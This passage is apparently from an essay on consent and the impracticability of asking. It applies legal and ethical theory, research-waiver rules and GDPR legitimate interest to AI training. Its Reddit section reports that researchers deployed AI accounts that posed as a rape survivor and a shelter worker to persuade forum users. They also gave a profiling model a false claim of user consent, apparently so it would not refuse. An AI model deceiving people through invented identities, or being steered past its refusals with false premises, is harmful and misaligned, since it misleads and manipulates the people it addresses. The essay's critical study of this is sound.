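Calabresi and Melamed also ask why the law punishes a thief instead of just charging him for what he took, when it lets a careless driver pay damages. They answer that a driver cannot bargain in advance with everyone he might hit, while a thief knows what he is going to take and from whom, so he could have made an offer. If he only had to pay the market price when caught, he could turn any property rule into a liability rule whenever he liked, so the law adds an extra penalty, which they call an "undefinable kicker". A developer that copies a newspaper's website is closer to the thief in this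 respect, since it knows whose work it is copying and how to reach the publisher. A developer that copies an anonymous post from a dead forum is closer to the driver.

Liability rules have their own drawback, since the official price can be wrong. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a landowner who says his plot is worth $12,000 to him when his neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing or he may love the place, and a court can't easily tell which.

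Developers who rely on impracticality often propose to act without permission or payment, which is more generous to them than a liability rule. Under a liability rule, a writer loses her veto but keeps a claim to the value of what was taken. If she has neither, then in Calabresi and Melamed's terms the law has given the entitlement to the developer, and she would have to persuade or pay the developer to stop.

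### A model of the missing agreement

A small model shows what the difficulty of asking can and cannot establish. Let *v* be the actor's gain from the act, *h* the loss to the person affected, and *t* the cost of asking her, all in the same units. A deal is worth making only if the gain covers both the loss and the cost of asking:

v − h > t

| | Gain (v) | Loss (h) | Cost of asking (t) | Would she agree if asking were free? | Is there a deal? |
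|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing person | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | Yes, for any payment between 0.2 and 1 | No |
| Unwilling person | 1 | 3 | 2 | No | No |

If the actor paid the willing person 0.5, that person would come out 0.3 ahead and the actor would keep 0.5. They never make this deal because asking costs 2. People who appeal to impracticality have this situation in mind, and here they are right that insisting on consent leaves both sides worse off.

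The unwilling person would lose 3 from an act worth only 1 to the actor, who cannot afford any payment she would accept. She would refuse even if asking were effortless. But asking is too difficult in both cases, so the actor asks neither person and neither says no. The two cases look the same from the outside because the difficulty of asking hides the unwilling person's refusal.

Knowing *t* does not help a company estimate *h*. A company that proves it could not have contacted a million writers still has no evidence of how many would have minded. It needs independent evidence, such as how similar people respond when asked, or whether the writers have already objected in some other way. The company is also a poor judge of that evidence, because it receives the gain while the writers bear the loss.

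The loss can be large even when nobody suffers physically or financially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical woman who has built her life around opposing cloning, and whose stored blood sample researchers use to improve it. She may never find out, and it is debatable whether she has been harmed, but she would certainly have refused. An illustrator who campaigns against image generators is in a similar position when a developer trains one on her drawings. For some people no payment would be enough, and in those cases *h* can't really be expressed as a number.

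Developers usually deal with people who would lose different amounts by being included. Suppose that, of 100 people, 90 would lose 0.2 each and 10 would lose 3 each, and the developer gains 1 from each person it includes.

| Policy | Actor's gain | Loss to the willing | Loss to the unwilling | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include everyone | 100 | 18 | 30 | 52 |
| Leave out the unwilling | 90 | 18 | 0 | 72 |
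| Include nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the total matters, including everyone is better than including nobody. The total would stay positive until more than about 28 of the 100 people were unwilling, so a decision based on it could override a large minority. Compensation does not solve the problem. If the actor pays everyone 0.5, the willing gain 0.3 each, but the unwilling still lose 2.5 each. To be sure of compensating the unwilling, the actor would have to pay everyone 3, for a total of 300, which is three times what it gained.

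The best policy is to leave out the ten unwilling people, and it beats including everyone by 20. Asking all 100 people would cost 200, which is more than that gain. But any method that lets the ten identify themselves for less than 20 is worth using, even on a crude count of costs and benefits that ignores rights. So the impracticality of asking everyone is not a reason to stop looking for a cheaper method.

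Good evidence about losses may itself be hard to get. In *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, Krier and Schwab (1995) complain that lawyers had turned Calabresi and Melamed's cautious analysis into a dogma that if bargaining is expensive, people should be allowed to act and pay damages. This works only if a court can estimate the damage, which may be as hard as bargaining. Suppose a factory could stop polluting for $100,000, and the pollution does $120,000 of damage, but the judge puts the damage at $90,000. The factory will pay the damages and keep polluting, although stopping would have cost less overall. In their table of the possibilities, Krier and Schwab write "Hopeless" for cases where bargaining fails and courts also estimate damages badly.

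The divorce post may belong in that part of the table. The developer cannot easily ask the woman, and nobody else can say how much it harms her to have a model trained on what she wrote. In such cases it seems fair for the developer to bear the risk of error, since it chose to act and stands to gain. For example, it could leave out the kinds of writing that people are most likely to regret, such as posts about illness or marriage, without knowing anything about the particular author.

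### Predicting agreement

A developer with good evidence that nearly every writer would have said yes might claim to have something as good as consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to similar reasoning by John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, and that it gives no independent reason for holding anyone to its terms.

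His reasoning starts from what real agreements do. If someone signs a contract that turns out badly for her, it can still be fair to hold her to it because she signed. A hypothetical agreement gives no such reason, so anyone defending its terms has to show directly that they are fair.

In another of Dworkin's examples, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he did not know what it was worth. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not justify making him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, a person who posted on a forum in 2009 might have agreed to any amount of copying, because hardly anyone then foresaw what companies would build from it. If she would refuse today, a developer that relies on what she would have agreed to in 2009 is like a buyer who insists on Monday's price.

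Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent survives this objection, because the Christian Scientist's likely refusal can count against a transfusion without binding anyone to a contract. Together, the two arguments suggest that a predicted refusal should count for more than a predicted agreement. A developer with good reason to think that someone would refuse has a strong reason to leave her out. If it predicts that she would agree, it can infer that the act will probably do her little harm, but she has not given permission.

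### A duty to contribute

Some philosophers think this discussion gives too much weight to asking. In *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018) argue that citizens have a duty to share their health information for research. The duty might be based on helping others when doing so is easy, on fairness to the earlier patients whose data improved everyone's treatment, or on a civic obligation to support public goods. They do not choose between these, but conclude that ethics committees should be able to waive consent for some studies even when asking is practicable.

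Dropping the impracticability test would be a radical change. In the guidelines that Siriwardana and colleagues compared, consent remains the standard wherever researchers can obtain it, even if a study meets every other condition for a waiver. Ballantyne and Schaefer argue that the test makes sense only if people have a right to decline, and they think the duty to contribute to research undermines that right when the burden is small.

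They also point out that, oddly, the test makes a project easier to excuse the more people it uses without asking. Very large studies pass fairly easily because they involve so many people, while a small study of an unusual group of patients may have to spend a lot of time and money tracking them down. This is a serious objection to relying on impracticality alone, and it is even stronger for AI training, where a developer can make asking harder by collecting more data. But it could equally be a reason to demand more of large projects.

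The proposal covers only existing data from public health systems, which Ballantyne and Schaefer regard as a public resource because public money helped create it. They would not force anyone into a drug trial, since that would violate bodily integrity. They want to replace the impracticability test with a test of public good. Sponsors could not censor the results, and nobody could patent or commercialise them. Committees would consider whether a study helps neglected groups and whether the researchers have consulted patients. They would also publish the minutes of their decisions, including refusals.

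A company that trains a commercial model on scraped text would fail this test. Extending the argument to say that every writer has learned from other writers and so owes something in return would not help the company, because that debt would be owed to other writers or to the public, not to a company that sells access to the model.

Ploug examines several versions of the duty of easy rescue, the idea that people must help others when doing so burdens them very little, and argues that none amounts to a perfect duty to take part in health record research. A person must fulfil a perfect duty, such as the duty not to kill, on every occasion. The duty to give to charity is usually thought to be imperfect, because people may choose when and to whom they give. If the duty to contribute data is also imperfect, a patient can fulfil it by joining a cancer study and still refuse to help with a commercial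 one, and researchers who use her records without her consent make that choice for her.

Even a perfect duty would not always entitle other people to enforce it. A man may have a duty to forgive his brother's debt, but the brother still may not take the money. Ballantyne and Schaefer accept that a duty to take part does not by itself justify compulsion, so they also rely on the low burden of data research. Their argument is therefore strongest when researchers have removed as many personal details as they can and the public broadly supports the work. They regard the loss of public trust as the most serious obstacle, and cite care.data, a British scheme for wider use of patient records that the government shelved after a public backlash.

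*Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* also starts from the duty of easy rescue, but keeps the impracticability test for studies that pose more than minimal risk. This is more sensible than dropping the test, because rescue becomes less easy as risk rises, which weakens the duty that was supposed to replace consent.

### Risks to everyone

Some acts affect so many people that getting everyone's consent is impossible. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares a company that releases a powerful AI model with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, but Häggström, who thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, complains that the head of OpenAI has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose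 lives he may be risking.

If each of the world's 8 billion people had a veto, no project affecting all of them could go ahead. If only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals. The same is true of many ordinary projects, and Häggström accepts that individual vetoes would have halted the technological progress that made societies rich. But he also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that informed consent, as doctors understand it, is the wrong test for projects on this scale.

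One alternative is to treat such risks as part of a fair exchange. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each of them gains the freedom to do risky things such as driving. Nozick thought it would be fairer to pay everyone for each risk they bear, but that the cost of working out the payments might make this impracticable. He also saw that the exchange is unfair to some people, such as children who die before they can impose any risks.

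Fried's exchange of risks is a weak justification for imposing catastrophic risk from AI. Almost everyone drives or benefits from roads, but only a few companies can build the most advanced models, and the rest of the world cannot impose a comparable risk on them. Nozick accepted some boundary crossings if the victims were compensated afterwards, but compensation is impossible if there are no survivors.

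Häggström proposes collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He says that neither condition is met at present. The losing side would not have consented, so the vote's authority would have to come from the fairness of the procedure. People in other countries would also face the same risk without having a vote. Still, an election would take the decision away from the people who profit from it.

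Impracticality is a particularly poor excuse here. Governments already ask hundreds of millions of people to vote, so asking is expensive but far from impossible. Unanimous consent is unattainable because some people would say no, and refusal is the one obstacle that Nozick expressly excluded as a justification for acting without consent.

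## Waivers of consent in research, and the Reddit persuasion experiment

The Common Rule, a regulation shared by many American federal agencies, sets five conditions for waiving consent. Impracticability is one of them, but a study must also meet the other four, and the ethics committee must record how it does so.

### The five conditions

A study can qualify for a waiver only if it poses no more than minimal risk. The regulation defines this by comparison with the risks of daily life, so a committee has to decide whose daily life to use. If it used each participant's own, it could approve more dangerous research on people in violent neighbourhoods than on people in safe ones. In its 2008 letter to HHS, SACHRP advised committees to use the risks familiar to an average person in the general population. The limit is then the same for everyone, but a study's risk still depends on who takes part.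 A questionnaire about combat, for example, may distress veterans but not students.

The second condition is that researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver. The third, added in 2017, is that if the study uses data that identify people, it could not practicably use anonymous data instead. A hospital does not need patients' names to count infections on each ward, but it may need them to match its records with death certificates.

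The waiver must also not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. SACHRP suggested several checks, the first being whether another law already gives people a right to be asked. If a researcher wants 20 years of named students' grades, American education law generally requires the students' written permission, and a committee can't waive that. SACHRP also gave the example of research on placentas, which hospitals often throw away but which have a special meaning in some cultures. A community could see their use without consent as a wrong.

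SACHRP's most searching question is whether the people in the study, in general, would object if they knew about the waiver and its purpose. This brings a form of hypothetical consent into the American system, though only as advice on how to read the rule. The question is also about the group as a whole, so if most patients would not mind, the objection of the woman who has built her life around opposing cloning does not change the answer.

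Finally, researchers must give participants further information afterwards "whenever appropriate". This is called debriefing, and it matters most when researchers have misled people. The psychologist who studies cheating, for example, can explain the experiment once it is over. SACHRP thought this condition usually does not apply to studies of existing records, so people in those studies may never learn that anyone used their data, and nobody finds out whether they would have objected.

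The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates trials of drugs and medical devices, long had no equivalent waiver. Its rules allowed exceptions mainly for emergencies and some military operations. In 2016, Congress gave it the power to add one. The FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) adopted the same five conditions and took effect in January 2024.

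The FDA also heard from people who wanted stricter conditions. One comment cited research suggesting that many people would not want to be in a study without their consent, and argued that researchers should have to show that an "appropriate majority" would agree. The FDA accepted that committees should consider whether a study is acceptable to the people in it. But it thought that proving majority agreement would be too burdensome, because people's decisions depend on factors such as how researchers approach them and whether they trust their doctor. So a committee may rely on its own guess about what patients would say.

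Another proposal was that researchers should still get consent from everyone they can practicably ask. The FDA rejected this too, partly to keep its rule identical to the Common Rule. This leaves a significant gap, because once a committee accepts that a study would fail if it used only consenting patients, the researchers need not ask anyone, even a patient sitting in front of them. A committee may still require researchers to ask the patients they can reach, and it should when asking is easy, because being unable to ask some people is no reason not to ask the others.

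### Research in emergencies

Some research without consent is far more dangerous than this. In a trial of a treatment for cardiac arrest, half the patients may die whatever the doctors do, and none of them can consent. A separate FDA rule covers such trials and replaces the minimal-risk limit with other protections.

| | Minimal-risk waiver | Emergency research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | No more than minimal | Can be high, but must be reasonable given the patient's condition |
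| Benefit to the participant | Not required | Must be possible |
| Reason for not asking | The study is impracticable with consent | The patient cannot answer and treatment cannot wait |
| People who could be asked | Researchers need not ask them | Researchers must try to reach a relative or other representative in time |
| Community | No duty to consult | Researchers must consult it and announce their plans beforehand, and publish the results |

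The patient must be in a life-threatening situation, and existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. This makes enrolling her easier to justify, because the alternative is often a treatment that isn't known to be better.

Consulting the community gives local people a chance to object while the researchers can still change the trial, and it makes the trial public. It isn't the same as getting consent, because nobody at a public meeting can agree on behalf of a patient who will collapse next month. Researchers don't have to do anything similar for minimal-risk studies, presumably because the harm should be too small to justify the effort. That reasoning is weaker for one that could harm a community as a whole while doing little to each of its members.

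### A model trained on children's records

*TEDDY*, a model that warns of coming illness in children, is a current example of medical AI trained on patients' records under a waiver. It probably meets the risk condition, because training on old diagnosis codes involves no physical intervention and the main danger is that private information gets out.

In 2013 SACHRP proposed to HHS that committees reviewing studies of records should consider the minimum information the researchers need, how sensitive it is, and how they will protect it. Codes contain less information than a doctor's notes, but a single code can record an overdose or a teenager's pregnancy. The developers decided not to release the records or the model, which removes two obvious ways such details could leak.

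The condition on identifiable data should also be easy to meet. The data for a model like this must show which visits belong to the same child, but a random number can do that as well as a name.

It is harder to say whether families would object. Many parents would probably accept a tool that helps a hospital catch illness early, but some of them might be angry if an insurer used it to set prices. A committee can't answer SACHRP's question about objections without knowing who will be allowed to use the model later, and it should make any limits on use part of its approval. The patients are also children, who may have their own views about what happened to their records when they grow up.

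The claim of impracticability is the weakest part of the case for a waiver. The committee relied on the difficulty of asking for consent, but the American rule requires that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver. The developers would therefore also need evidence that differences between people who consent and people who don't would make the model less accurate for some children.

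SACHRP's 2013 proposal would have let committees consider cost, convenience and speed after deciding that a waiver did no damage to a study's ethics or scientific rigour. It would also have replaced "practicably" with "reasonably", but the 2017 revision of the Common Rule kept "practicably".

### The experiment on r/changemyview

Users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post opinions they accept may be flawed and invite others to argue against them. Anyone who changes their mind can award a mark called a delta to the person who persuaded them. The forum has about 3.8 million members, and it is attractive for studying persuasion because they record their own changes of mind.

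Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how language models wrote sixteen possible replies to a post, another model compared them in a tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic, some were tailored to the person who had written the post, and some came from a model the researchers had trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

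To tailor a reply, the researchers had another model read the person's earlier posts and guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for this step, which said that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The researchers presumably included this false statement so that the model would not refuse to profile people.

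The researchers started with 34 accounts, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), but within two weeks 21 had been hidden from other members. The remaining 13 posted around 10 to 15 comments a day, which the researchers called negligible on a forum with 7,000 posts a day. The forum's volunteer moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied contains 1,532.

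Many of the comments were harmless, such as one defending the seasoning of Costco's roast chicken, but others were written in the voices of invented people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces a long comment in which an account describes being the victim of statutory rape at 15. Another account argued against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

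These lapses were common. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some identity or personal experience. They also report that 46.1% referred to the identity of the person being addressed, but this figure is a poor measure of profiling because their method counted comments that merely mentioned teenagers or American tourists, and the archive doesn't show which replies the researchers had tailored.

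Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* reports that the researchers found their AI to be three to six times as successful as humans at changing people's minds. A delta is a limited measure of this because it records that someone conceded a point in public, and nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later. Some of the accounts that gave deltas may also have been bots.

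### Asking the users

The researchers said revealing the use of AI would have made the study "unfeasible". They argued that earlier experiments had used artificial settings, often with paid participants, and could not show how people behave when they don't suspect anyone is trying to persuade them. People facing a real propaganda campaign would not suspect it. The researchers also said the university's ethics committee had accepted that prior consent was impractical.

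Part of this is right. A label saying "an AI wrote this comment to test whether it can change your mind" would change how someone reads the comment. As with the psychologist's study of cheating, a committee following SACHRP's advice could have accepted this as a reason not to label each comment.

The Reddit researchers might still have been able to ask people for some form of consent. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation. They describe experiments in which people agree to take part in a study of how they read the news and learn only afterwards that it was about fake news. Murphy and Greene think researchers should still tell people at the start that they are in a study.

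The Zurich team could have tried something similar by asking members to volunteer for a study of online debate in which, over several months, some of the replies they received might come from the researchers. The volunteers would not have known which ones. They would also have been a little more suspicious than other members, and perhaps more open-minded, so the study might have given a poor estimate of how easily AI persuades people who suspect nothing. But by randomly giving each volunteer's posts generic or tailored replies, the researchers could still have learned whether tailoring helps.

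Whether obtaining consent was impracticable depends on the study's aim. If the aim was to measure how people are persuaded when they don't know they are in an experiment, consent was impossible by definition. An ethics committee should be wary of an aim that rules out consent, and should ask how much researchers could still learn from a study with a more modest aim.

### Asking the moderators

Whether or not it was practical to ask users, the researchers could easily have asked the moderators before the experiment began. They wrote to them only in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. Asking earlier would not have spoiled the result, because the moderators could have agreed without telling the members.

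Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that researchers who work in a community need the consent of whoever has authority over it. The rule was originally meant for rural communities, but she thinks it applies equally to schools, where researchers ask the administration first. She would have treated the moderators the same way, because they have taken on a duty to protect the forum.

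Moderators are volunteers whom most members never chose, and they can't consent on behalf of 3.8 million people. A head teacher can't consent on behalf of every pupil's parents either, but she can keep researchers out of the school, and they need her agreement before they ask whether they also need anything from the families. Moderators who knew about the study might have treated the fake accounts leniently, but the researchers could have dealt with that by not telling them which accounts were fake.

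The real difficulty in getting consent was that the moderators would have refused, as they wrote when they told members about the experiment in April. They had already refused in the forum's public rules, which banned undisclosed AI content before the experiment began.

The researchers knew about the rule. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes a statement in which they apologised for breaking it but said that the topic's importance made the study crucial, "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They were arguing that the research was valuable enough to override a refusal, and no longer that consent was impractical to obtain. For that argument to work, they needed to show that a great deal depended on this experiment and that nobody could learn nearly as much in another way.

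One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who came to them first, and pointed to a list of studies that the forum had taken part in. The moderators objected to this experiment because the team had not asked them and had manipulated members instead of observing them.

A reader who commented on the same article suggested a way to consult the members too. The researchers could have asked the forum whether it would permit deceptive experiments in general. The suggestion drew on the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argued that people can approve a type of secret without learning the secret, as citizens may agree that the army should keep its war plans hidden. The reader expected most members to refuse, but their answer would have been worth knowing.

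### Was the risk minimal?

The Common Rule did not govern the Swiss study, but its conditions are a useful test of it. When the moderators complained and asked the university to stop the researchers from publishing, the university replied that the project had produced important insights and that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal".

This argument has some merit. People on Reddit argue with strangers every day, and some of those strangers lie about who they are. The members of this forum had even invited others to change their minds. The researchers said they read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful.

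Hurst also starts from the risks of daily life, but she thinks the invented trauma therapist would probably have made the study more than low-risk, since people don't usually share traumatic events in daily life. The fake account of statutory rape appeared under a post about sexual violence against men. Survivors were more likely than most people to be reading that discussion, and SACHRP asks committees to consider how vulnerable the actual participants are. A survivor who confided in that account, or took comfort from it, would later have learned that they had been talking to a program.

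The researchers' two main claims are also in tension. They said the study was vital because AI persuasion might be dangerous, and that taking part in it was safe. Both can be true, because changing one person's mind about roast chicken does little harm, while using the same technique across an election could do a lot. But the topics here included rape and race, and a team that expects its comments to be unusually persuasive can't treat them as just a few more among 7,000.

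Some of the harm fell on the forum rather than on any one participant. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were debating with people. A committee that adds up the risks to each individual could easily miss this kind of harm. Jaidka and Ahmed make a similar point, and suggest that future guidelines require researchers to consult communities and ban researchers from impersonating identities in forums like this one.

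### Data, rights and debriefing

The profiling would also have been hard to justify under the condition on identifiable data. Most Reddit users write under pseudonyms, but years of posts can reveal a lot about someone, and a model searched these users' posts for sensitive traits. The researchers needed the post histories only to tailor replies, so they could have tested generic replies without profiling anyone.

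SACHRP's first question about rights was whether another law protects the people in a study. Swissinfo reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about possible violations, particularly in the profiling, but had not opened a formal investigation at that point.

Committees usually have to guess whether people would have objected if they had known, but this time the members found out, and many were furious. Angry people are more likely to comment than indifferent ones, so the reaction doesn't show what most of the 3.8 million thought. The ban on undisclosed AI is better evidence, because it existed before anyone had heard of the experiment. Members had agreed to let strangers try to persuade them on the understanding that the strangers were people. That matters more when a comment relies on experience, because an argument about public transport is equally good whoever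 makes it, but "I work at a shelter, and I've seen this" is worthless if it isn't true.

A commenter suggested to the FDA that whenever a committee waives consent, researchers should still write the consent form they would have used, from the participant's point of view. The FDA rejected this as extra work without a clear benefit. It would have been useful in the Reddit experiment, where the form would have had to say something like "we will guess your ethnicity from your old posts, and a program posing as a rape victim may reply to you". Anyone writing that would have found it hard to keep believing that members wouldn't mind.

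Hurst adds that researchers who have not asked for consent must tell participants as soon as possible, explain why, and let them withdraw their data. The Zurich team contacted the moderators as part of a planned disclosure, but most members learned about the experiment almost six weeks later, from the moderators' announcement on April 26. Someone who had argued with a fake account in November had gone five months without knowing by then.

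### What the ethics committee did

The university's committee had reviewed the project in April 2024, as one of four related studies. A spokesperson explained to 404 Media that the committee had called this one "exceptionally challenging" and had told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers later emphasised that the committee had accepted that prior consent was impractical. If they had also followed its advice about the rules, they would have needed the forum's permission to run the experiment.

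The Zurich researchers could decide for themselves whether to follow the committee's advice, because its opinions were not binding. By contrast, an American committee that applies the Common Rule has to find that a study meets each condition before the study can go ahead without consent. The university also says that responsibility lay with the researchers, because the lead researcher had left by September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards.

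The moderators also complained, as quoted in Search Engine Journal, that the committee had approved arguments based on people's values and that the team switched to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. If so, even the part of the committee's opinion that favoured the researchers did not cover what they did. Under the FDA's rule, a study loses its waiver if a change raises its risk above minimal.

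The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The researchers eventually apologised and chose not to publish. That was probably the right decision, but it meant that much of the knowledge supposed to justify the experiment was never published.

### Other ways to study persuasion

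The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were. In a test like this, a model can write a reply to an old post and paid judges can compare it with the replies people wrote at the time, so no member of the forum receives a message from a machine posing as a person.

This avoids the deception, but it can't show whether a reply would have changed the poster's mind, because a judge can call an argument convincing without holding the view it attacks. An archive also can't show how the poster would have responded, or whether she would have trusted a commenter who claimed to share her background. The Zurich researchers were right that they could not have measured these things offline.

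Using the archive raises a consent problem of its own, because the members wrote their posts for one another. OpenAI's agreement with Reddit was not an agreement with them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper based on Reddit posts, which its authors retracted after the community complained. It also cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics committee or anything similar. Still, analysing a post intrudes much less on its author than trying to change her mind under a false identity.

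Researchers have since used experiments with recruited participants to answer some questions that can't be answered from the archive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI was reliably more persuasive. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children, so the effect wasn't limited to survey answers.

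Researchers had still set up these conversations, which is what the Zurich team complained about, and newer evidence suggests the complaint had some merit. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their views had moved by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for other participants after a single openly persuasive conversation.

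So the setting matters a great deal, as the Zurich researchers said. But Kalla's experiment also shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion over a long period without entering anyone's forum. People can sign up to use a chatbot, knowing that it is one, and learn later what it was trying to do. This would not show how well an AI persuades people who think it is human, the one thing the Reddit experiment was unusually well placed to measure. Researchers who still want to measure that on a forum can first ask the moderators for permission.

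## Training AI on personal data under legitimate interest

A company that trains a commercial model on text from the web usually doesn't need an ethics committee's approval, but in Europe it must comply with the GDPR because the text contains personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR requires the company to have at least one of six legal grounds for using such data, which are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets a company use personal data without consent if the use is necessary and people's interests and rights do not outweigh the company's own.

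The GDPR does not rank its legal grounds for processing personal data, which include consent and legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, confirmed this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A developer that relies on legitimate interest is therefore claiming that it had no duty to get consent, rather than asking for an exception to that duty, so the difficulty of getting consent should not matter.

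Regulators and courts still cite the difficulty of asking people for consent when they explain why scrapers don't rely on it, excuse developers from informing people individually, or tolerate sensitive data that developers collected by accident.

### Why scrapers do not rely on consent

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation, so the text may still change. The guidelines cover private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI, or that train on data someone else has scraped. The EDPB writes that consent "would most probably not be an applicable legal basis". A scraper has no relationship with the people whose data it collects and probably can't identify all of them, let alone ask for their consent beforehand.

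The regulators conclude that scrapers will need another legal ground when they can't get consent, not that scraping may go ahead without one. If a scraping project also fails the legitimate interest test, it is illegal, however hard it would have been to ask for consent.

The EDPB also says that posting on a public page doesn't count as consent to a company scraping the post, and neither does a website's lack of a robots.txt file. Some people don't even know that information about them is online.

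### What counts as necessary

A company that relies on legitimate interest has to pass a three-step test. It must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own.

Most developers can easily pass the first step. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives building a chatbot to help users as an example. Commercial interests count too. The developer of a general-purpose model may not yet know what people will use it for, so the regulators recommend in their 2026 guidelines that the developer at least state its objective, such as whether the model is for research or for sale.

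The second step, necessity, is to check whether the company could achieve the same thing less intrusively. Suppose it wants a model that writes business letters in Danish. It could scrape everything in Danish, including forums where people discuss their illnesses, or only company websites and official documents, with the names replaced. If the smaller collection works equally well, the larger one is unnecessary, even if the company could never have contacted the people on the forums. If the company does need the forums, it can pass this step without showing that it was unable to email their members.

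If the GDPR's legal grounds have no ranking, the necessity test for legitimate interest cannot require a company to prove that consent was impossible, because that would rank consent above legitimate interest. Article 9 does contain a condition of that kind. It lets doctors use an unconscious patient's health data to save her life because she is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". Article 6 has no such wording for legitimate interest.

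In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The court noted that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. Asking can therefore be the less intrusive method when an organisation already deals with the people concerned. The EDPB likewise says that the available alternatives may depend on whether such a relationship exists. The tennis case was about selling data rather than training on it, but the same reasoning could make it harder for a social network to justify using its members' posts without asking them.

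The regulators suggest more technical measures for scrapers. Before collecting anything, a developer should consider synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data, and should exclude sites used mainly by children and sites that block crawlers. Filters can then remove phone numbers and social security numbers, which have recognisable formats.

It is harder to say how well the less intrusive method has to work. The EDPB asks for one that is "equally effective". But a footnote in its 2024 opinion quotes Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the Court of Justice, who took a stricter view in a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreigners. He thought an alternative did not have to be the most effective, and that "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately".

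The choice between these standards matters a great deal for AI. When Fan and colleagues trained small models without the sites that block AI crawlers, the average score barely changed, but the models handled facts from tables and lists worse. A developer could cite that loss to argue that the smaller dataset wasn't equally effective, but would have a much weaker case if the dataset only had to produce an adequate model. Maduro's standard is better because adding more data nearly always helps with something, so a test that any small improvement can satisfy hardly limits what a company collects.

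### Weighing the interests

The third step is the balancing test, which weighs the company's interest in the model against the interests of the people whose data it uses. For the EDPB, those include people's control over their own data and the risk that they will write less freely if they think companies are collecting everything. It gives more weight to private matters such as money or location, and to data about children. It also considers that developers can't easily delete someone's data from a trained model.

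People's reasonable expectations matter too. In one of the regulators' examples, a person uploads material to an open platform that tells its users it permits scraping, so she can reasonably expect developers to use it. In another, the platform blocks crawlers and states that nobody may train AI on its users' data, so she can't be expected to foresee that someone will.

A writer who is quite sure that companies will copy her work may still object to it, so her expectation doesn't amount to permission. If companies could create the expectation by scraping a lot, they could make scraping lawful by doing it often enough. The regulators guard against this to some extent by saying that people can't always expect scraping for every purpose, even now that generative AI is familiar.

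If people's interests outweigh a company's, the company can add safeguards and weigh the interests again. These safeguards must go beyond what the law already requires. The EDPB suggests, for example, a list on which people can object before the scraping starts, which gives anyone who doesn't want their data used an easy way to identify themselves.

One of the regulators' examples shows how much safeguards matter. A company collects voice recordings from public websites to build and sell a voice generator. It can't rely on legitimate interest even though the recordings were public, because it does nothing extra to protect them or prevent misuse, and a tool that imitates voices can be used to impersonate the people recorded. The example doesn't rule out legitimate interest for a company that takes such precautions.

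The company that generally passes is building a text model, and it does a lot more:

- It uses only open sources, and only material that the people concerned have clearly made public themselves.
- It leaves out copyrighted works whose owners have objected.
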